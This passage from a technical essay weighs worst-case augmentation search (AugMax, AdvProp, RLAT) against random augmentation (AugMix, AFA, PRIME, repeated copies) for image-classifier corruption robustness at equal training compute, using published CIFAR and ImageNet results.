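The best evidence comes from papers by two groups that trained the same networks with AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet for 100 epochs, and Wang and colleagues trained it for 200. Both groups trained a ResNeXt for 200 epochs, which gives a rough check on whether their set-ups were otherwise similar.

| Network trained with AugMix | Hendrycks and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
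|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 88.8% (100 epochs) | 89.0% (200 epochs) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 64.1% (100 epochs) | 64.6% (200 epochs) |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10-C | 89.1% (200 epochs) | 89.1% (200 epochs) |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C | 65.1% (200 epochs) | 65.4% (200 epochs) |

Doubling the training time seems to have added only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the ResNeXt scores suggest that some of the larger gain is due to other differences. When both methods use the same Wide ResNet with the same normalisation layers, AugMax leads AugMix by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on CIFAR-100-C. The search therefore looks more useful on these datasets than training twice as long with random augmentation.

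This favours AugMax but isn't conclusive, because doubling AugMix's epochs may not match AugMax's compute. With ten search steps and no early stopping, AugMax needs 13 passes for every three that AugMix needs, so AugMix would get about 870 epochs in an equal-compute comparison. The first doubling brought only a small gain, so the remaining epochs are unlikely to close the gap.

Longer training may help more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. AugMix raised the Wide ResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 68.1%, which could mean that 90 epochs were too few to learn the harder training images. AugMax's lead is also much smaller on ImageNet, at 0.4 points of corruption accuracy, so a modest benefit from 41 or more extra epochs would remove it.

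No clean test compares these methods with random augmentation at equal compute. Vaish and colleagues mention an AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, but it is weak evidence because AugMix alone does worse than AugMix with random waves in their main results. They may have meant a different AugMix network, and they didn't train any single method for both 90 and 180 epochs.

Robustness may also keep improving for longer with a broader random augmentation than with AugMix. Siedel and colleagues' best combination scored about a point higher on CIFAR-10-C after 600 epochs than in shorter runs, though the runs may have differed in other ways.

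### More random copies of each image

Extra compute could also go into more augmented copies of each image. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, found that this improves test accuracy even when total compute stays the same.

For example, a batch of 256 could contain 256 different photographs, each altered once, or 64 photographs, each altered four times. Both batches use 768 units of compute and produce one weight update. The second covers fewer photographs, but its gradient depends less on which alteration each photograph received. Fort and colleagues conclude that the randomness from the choice of alteration harms generalisation. Using several altered copies of each photograph, they trained a large network called NFNet-F5 to 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

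Their results show that using repeated copies of each image improves on the usual random baseline of one copy per image without extra compute, so a worst-case method may need to beat this stronger baseline. The results are for ordinary test accuracy, though, and don't show that repeated copies help with noise or fog.

AugMix already uses two altered copies of each image in its consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues found that two copies worked better than one, but a third brought only a marginal gain. Giving AugMix many more copies may therefore be a poor use of the compute saved by not searching for worst-case augmentations.

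The most informative test would be to train two networks on the same random copies with equal total compute, one on the average loss and the other on the maximum. With four copies, the second network could be updated twice for every update to the first. Gong and colleagues compare the two losses mathematically, but they do not train any network on the average loss over several copies.

Müller and Hutter compared TrivialAugment, which augments at random, with Adversarial AutoAugment and found almost identical clean accuracy. Both methods used eight copies of each image, so they needed similar compute. This is close to an equal-compute test of worst-case augmentation, but the adversary was used to select the policies that produced the copies, and training kept all the copies, including the easy ones.

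For comparison with AugMax, Wang and colleagues tested choosing the worst of five sets of operation strengths. This method takes more compute than AugMix and gave much lower accuracy, so the comparison needs no adjustment for compute.

### Random methods that cost less

Some random methods match AugMax while using much less compute. AFA, which adds random waves, needs two full passes per training image without the consistency loss. Vaish and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The AugMax scores they list for these datasets are the same as those Wang and colleagues obtained after 200 epochs.

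AFA did at least as well as AugMax on the corrupted versions of both datasets, using 200 passes per training image over the whole run. AugMax needed at least 800 passes, even if every search stopped after one step, and up to 2,600 if searches ran for ten steps.

PRIME needs no more network passes than standard training, though it uses more memory, and it did much better than AugMax on ImageNet-C. With a fixed compute budget, one can therefore do at least as well without AugMax's search, although searching over AFA's or PRIME's alterations might still be worth the extra compute.

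RLAT is better evidence for using an adversary. On CIFAR-10-C, it improved AugMix almost as much as the consistency loss did, and it uses six units of compute per image instead of nine. But on ImageNet-100-C, the consistency loss helped much more.

AdvProp also needs about nine units with a one-step attack. Fast AdvProp reports that AdvProp's accuracy drops severely on an ordinary training budget. This is one of the few direct tests of a worst-case method at fixed compute, but it doesn't compare AdvProp with a random method on corrupted images.

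### The case for paying for a search

The extra training time matters little for a widely used network, though, because training happens once and the network may then classify billions of images. According to Wang and colleagues' timings, AugMax adds about 41 hours to AugMix's 91 for a 90-epoch ImageNet run on one GPU. Once the network is in use, AugMax's search no longer runs, and only one of the network's two sets of batch-normalisation layers is active.

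Worst-case search doesn't slow the finished network, but neither do longer random training or extra copies. This is an advantage only over spending the compute on a larger network, which needs more compute every time it is used. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet-C results, a ResNet-50 trained with AdvWavAug scored an mCE of 69.0, and an ordinary ResNet-152 scored 69.1. Both need roughly three times the training compute of an ordinary ResNet-50, but the ResNet-152 also needs nearly three times the compute to classify an image. If speed in use matters, AdvWavAug is clearly the better of the two. The comparison doesn't include a ResNet-50 with three times as much random training.

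Another reply is that random methods may stop improving with more compute. The AugMix results on CIFAR support this for longer training, and the marginal gain from a third copy supports it for more copies. None of these papers tests this over the full range that an equal-compute comparison would require, or with a broader method such as PRIME.

A search can also find failures that random sampling would almost never produce. Five gradient steps use 15 units of compute, enough to try 15 random alterations with forward passes alone. If one alteration in ten causes a mistake, 15 draws have a 79% chance of including at least one, so a gradient search would help little. If only one in a thousand does, the chance falls to 1.5%, and a gradient search could be far more efficient. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, for example, adversarial mixing had its largest lead over random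 mixing when the useful colours were rarest.

AugMax's search is probably closer to the first case, since it adjusts only three numbers and moves them a limited distance. A test that needs little compute would be to make 15 random mixtures of the same three chains, train on the one with the highest loss, and compare the result with five steps of AugMax. The chains would be computed only once, so both searches would take about the same compute. If the random search did as well, AugMax wouldn't need gradients, but a comparison with longer AugMix training would still be needed to show whether searching helps at all.
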